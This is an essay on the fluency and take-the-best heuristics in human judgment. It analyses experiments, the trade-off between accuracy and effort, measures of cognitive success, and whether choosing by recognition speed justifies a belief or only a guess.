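Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, review their own experiments on whether simple strategies save effort. In many of them, people played a stock market game, choosing between invented companies using facts shown on a screen. In one version, take-the-best paid slightly better than weighing all the facts. Sixty per cent of participants used it when they could concentrate, but only 26 per cent did when they also had to count the nines in a stream of digits. The others weighed several facts.

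If weighing facts were hard work, counting digits should have made people use the simpler rule more often. Bröder and Newell conclude that combining a few facts takes little effort, and that counting digits made it harder to work out which strategy paid better. People who used take-the-best in such games also scored slightly higher on intelligence tests, which fits this explanation.

The result was different when people had to retrieve the facts from memory. In another experiment, participants learned details about suspects in an invented crime and later judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. A demanding second task made them use take-the-best more often. In several experiments, response times also rose with the number of facts people had to retrieve to use take-the-best.

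People also have to retrieve facts about cities from memory, so choosing by retrieval speed probably saves them the effort of finding those facts. Once a person has remembered that one city has a busy airport, though, ignoring that fact saves almost no effort. These experiments did not offer retrieval speed as an alternative, so they do not show how much effort it saves.

Deciding how to decide can lead to a regress, which Thorstad (2022) discusses in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. To avoid it, people need to choose a strategy for each pair with little effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict each strategy's accuracy and duration from features of the problem. For example, a person might learn to search for facts only when the stakes are high and the cities are in a country they know well.

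People may be slow to revise such a habit. In one experiment that Bröder and Newell review, the payoffs changed after 80 choices so that a different strategy became better. Most participants kept using their old strategy, and even a hint about the change hardly helped.

### One choice and a hundred choices

Suppose one person goes by speed with a validity of .58 and another tosses a coin for each pair.

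| Number of pairs | Person using speed scores higher | Tie | Guesser scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| 10 | 56% | 17% | 28% |
| 100 | 86% | 3% | 11% |

(The middle row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

After ten pairs, the person using speed has an only slightly better than even chance of being ahead, but after 100 the advantage is fairly dependable. At the rates measured in Berlin, a person would have to compare between 300 and 435 pairs to find 100 where the heuristic applies.

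These percentages assume that errors in different pairs are independent. That would not hold if the same cities appeared repeatedly. Fifteen cities make 105 pairs, and each city appears in 14 of them. One small city with a famous name could cause many errors, so 105 pairs made from 15 cities protect less against bad luck than 105 pairs that share no cities.

The expected gain from each choice is 8 per cent of the stake, however many choices the person makes. Repetition only makes the total more predictable. It is therefore rational to go by speed even for a single pair, as long as the gain is worth the effort of noticing the speed.

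But a single result is weak evidence of whether the strategy was a good one. *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that success in one case is largely luck, so we should judge any strategy by its performance across similar problems. This leaves open which problems count as similar. A person who saw an advertisement for one of two companies this morning shouldn't treat that pair like any other. A better policy would be to choose the name that came to mind faster unless there is an obvious irrelevant reason why it did.

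### Adding speed to the facts

One might object that a rational person would use both speed and facts instead of choosing between them. Suppose speed and one fact each favour one of the two cities in every pair, with validities of .58 and .65, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 pairs, we would expect the following:

| | Fact is right | Fact is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is right | 377 | 203 |
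| Speed is wrong | 273 | 147 |

When speed and the fact agree, the person should choose the city they both favour, which is right in 377 pairs and wrong in 147. When they disagree, the person should follow the fact, which is right in 273 pairs and wrong in 203. The best way of combining them therefore gives 377 + 273 = 650 right answers, the same number as following the fact alone.

Following the fact is the best policy even if its errors and those of speed aren't independent. When the two disagree, the fact must be right more often, because it is right more often overall and both are equally accurate when they agree. If they agreed in 70 per cent of pairs instead of 52, following the fact would still give the best accuracy, .65.

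The person can still use speed to judge how confident to be, which can help in deciding whether to look up the answer. If the errors are independent, the chosen city is the larger one 72 per cent of the time when speed and the fact agree, but only 57 per cent of the time when they disagree. For the person in the earlier example, who has already recalled a fact, looking up the populations would be worth it at stakes above about 78 cents if speed and the fact disagree, but only above about $1.19 if they agree.

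Speed can improve accuracy in other cases. If the person has no facts, it raises accuracy from .50 to .58. It can also help if they have several weak facts. Two independent facts, each with a validity of .60, conflict in 48 per cent of pairs, and using speed instead of guessing in those pairs raises overall accuracy from .60 to about .64. If the validities are .65 and .60, speed raises accuracy only from .65 to about .66. In this case, speed and the weaker fact together should outweigh the stronger one.

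How much a person loses by following only the strongest cue depends on the other cues. Hogarth and Karelaia, who analyzed take-the-best and other simple strategies, likewise include the weights of the cues in an environment among the factors that determine which strategy is more accurate.

When recognition speeds differ greatly, speed can also be a more accurate guide than a fact. In Hertwig and colleagues' second study, fluency validity reached .71 for the half of city pairs with larger speed gaps. A person who knows a fact with a validity of .65 could follow speed in that half and the fact in the other, and would be right in 68 per cent of pairs instead of 65.

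That gain assumes the fact is no more accurate when the gap is large, but facts are probably more accurate for those pairs too. For companies and music artists, fluency validity stayed below .65 even with larger gaps, so the fact would still be the better guide.

### When people choose against speed

Hertwig and colleagues' conclusion that the heuristic performs about as well as knowledge depends on how accurate the students were when they chose the name they had recognised more slowly.

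| | Fluency validity | Accuracy when choosing the slower name |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | .66 | .59 |
| Companies | .58 | .47 |
| Music artists | .58 | .52 |

The example with 1,000 pairs shows how much accuracy depends on which pairs are counted. Someone who always followed the fact would be right in 65 per cent of all pairs. They would choose the slower name in 476 pairs and be right in 273 of them, or 57 per cent. This is below the fluency validity of .58, even though the fact is more accurate than speed.

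The selection leaves out all the pairs in which the fact and speed were both right, and the smaller number in which both were wrong. A fairer benchmark for the right-hand column is therefore .50. When a person chooses the slower name, the faster name is correct whenever the person is wrong, so an accuracy above .50 in these pairs means the person gained by not following speed.

By this benchmark, students did better than speed for cities and slightly better for music artists, but slightly worse for companies. Across all the pairs to which the heuristic applied, their accuracy was also higher than fluency validity for cities and artists but lower for companies. Knowledge therefore had a small advantage in two of the three groups, although the original comparison favoured speed in all three.

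The accuracy figures are also imprecise. Students chose the slower city in only about four pairs each. The standard deviation between students was .34, which gives the average of .59 a standard error of about .04.

### Accuracy, environment and effort

If accuracy is all that matters, a person should use whichever method is most likely to give the right answer. They should choose the option they recognize faster when they have no other information. But they should also spend an hour recalling facts to gain one percentage point of accuracy on a ten-cent question, which few people would call rational.

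Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, judge a way of reasoning by how well it predicts the world rather than by whether it obeys the rules of logic or probability. They define cognitive success as validity multiplied by applicability, so an accurate strategy that rarely applies scores poorly.

With one point for a right answer and none otherwise, the fluency heuristic's success in Berlin was .23 × .67 = .15 for cities and .18 for both companies and music artists. Success was lowest for cities, even though the heuristic was most accurate for them and improved the most on guessing.

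Schurz and Hertwig's own example, a competition to predict 1,514 Australian football matches, avoids this problem. The five best human forecasters predicted only 12 to 39 per cent of the matches and were right in 64 to 68 per cent of those. Their overall scores fit a rule that gives half a point for each skipped match. Under this rule, the fluency heuristic scores .54 for cities, .53 for companies and .52 for music artists, which reverses the order. Schurz and Hertwig expect robust results to hold when the scoring changes, but this order does not. Half a point for skipped pairs seems fairer here, because a person can always guess when the heuristic does not apply.

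The best overall score in the football competition, .58, came from a method that averaged the available forecasts and gave more weight to forecasters with better records. The best human forecaster scored .55. In a domain that is hard to predict, being right 58 per cent of the time may be as good as anyone can manage, so a low validity does not by itself make a strategy irrational.

Schurz and Hertwig count effort mainly as a limit on applicability, because people cannot use a method that requires more effort than they can make. Lieder and Griffiths instead subtract the cost of a person's time from the value of the answer, as in the table of stakes. The two approaches can favor different methods. Suppose a person could recall useful facts for every pair with five seconds of effort. By Schurz and Hertwig's measure, choosing by facts is better than choosing by speed, because its accuracy is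 .65 rather than .58. By Lieder and Griffiths's measure, choosing by speed is better for a ten-cent question if the person values their time at more than about $5 an hour.

Lieder and Griffiths's standard seems better suited to small questions, where effort matters even when the person could manage it. But whether a strategy counts as rational under this standard depends on how much weight effort is given relative to accuracy. A researcher who set that weight after seeing what people chose could justify either strategy. To avoid this, researchers could measure the weight separately, for example by asking people how much money they would want for spending ten more minutes recalling facts about cities.

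### A belief or only a guess

Even if it is rational to answer "San Francisco" because that name came to mind faster, it may not be rational to believe that San Francisco is larger. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue that a guess can be reasonable even when it is probably wrong. Suppose someone thinks a student has a 38 per cent chance of going to Yale, 30 per cent of going to Harvard, 20 per cent of going to Stanford and 12 per cent of going to New York University. "Yale" is a reasonable guess, but "Harvard" is not. They explain this as a trade-off between being accurate and being informative. "Yale or Harvard" is more likely to be true than "Yale", but it is less specific.

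In a paired comparison, naming either city is equally informative, so a guesser should name the more likely one. An accuracy of .58, or even .51, is enough to justify following the rule. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) gives a different account of guessing from Dorst and Mandelkern's, but disagreements about how to weigh accuracy against specificity matter little when there are only two cities to choose from.

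If three cities have chances of 40, 35 and 25 per cent of being the largest, the first city is the best guess. But if someone asks whether the first city is the largest, the best guess is no. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that this kind of conflict is hard to avoid if our best guesses should both follow the probabilities and be consistent with each other. The conflict can't arise with two cities, because the more likely one always has a better than even chance.

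Whether .58 is also enough for belief depends on what belief requires. According to the Lockean thesis, which Dorst and Mandelkern discuss, people should believe whatever they are sufficiently confident of. If the threshold is .90, an answer based on speed falls far short. A person who believed ten such answers would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of being right about all of them, if the errors were independent. (Ten beliefs held with 90 per cent confidence would all be true only 35 per cent of the time, so a high threshold makes this problem smaller but does not remove it.)

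Dorst and Mandelkern are sympathetic to Ben Holguín's weaker view that a person's beliefs are their best guesses. On this view, the person can believe that San Francisco is larger. This fits one ordinary way of speaking, since people often say "I think it's San Francisco" when they are far from sure.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Dusi, in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, proposes judging reliability relative to the environment in which a person reasons. Going by speed might then justify beliefs about American cities but not about the ages of celebrities. If "usually" means more than half the time, a validity of .58 is enough, but that is a very low standard. The verdict also depends on how we describe the process. Going by any noticeable difference in speed may have a validity of .58, while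 going by large differences between cities has a validity of about .70.

Thorstad distinguishes two ways of connecting a rational process with the belief it produces. On the indirect view, the belief gets its rationality from the process, so it is rational if going by speed was rational. On the direct view, which Thorstad adopts, we should judge the two separately. A person could then be right to spend no more time on a ten-cent question and still have too little evidence to believe the answer. The direct view seems more plausible here, because lowering the stake makes it less worthwhile to look for facts without making San Francisco any more likely to be the larger city.

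In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad develops this into a theory of how people with limited abilities should inquire, and argues that the reasons for pursuing a question are not purely about truth and evidence. In Syndicate's symposium on the book (*Symposium Introduction*), Alexandra Peláez replies that an inquiry, once begun, must still meet its own standards, such as weighing counterevidence. By those standards, a person who remembers a relevant fact and ignores it has inquired badly, even if little was at stake. Thorstad answers that whether an inquiry is good or bad of its kind doesn't settle how a person ought to inquire.

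Z Quanbeck objects in the same discussion that Thorstad's theory is too demanding to excuse many apparent biases. Suppose recalling facts would cost a person 6 per cent of the stake and raise their accuracy by seven points. Going by speed would leave them worse off by only 1 per cent of the stake, but it would be a mistake if they must always choose the best option. It would be acceptable if a rational choice only has to be good enough.

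The difference between a guess and a belief matters most if the person uses the answer again. Suppose they are later offered a $5 bet on "San Francisco", so that looking up the answer would be well worth the minute it takes. They have a reason to check if they remember that the answer was only a guess, but they may not think of checking if they have come to believe it.
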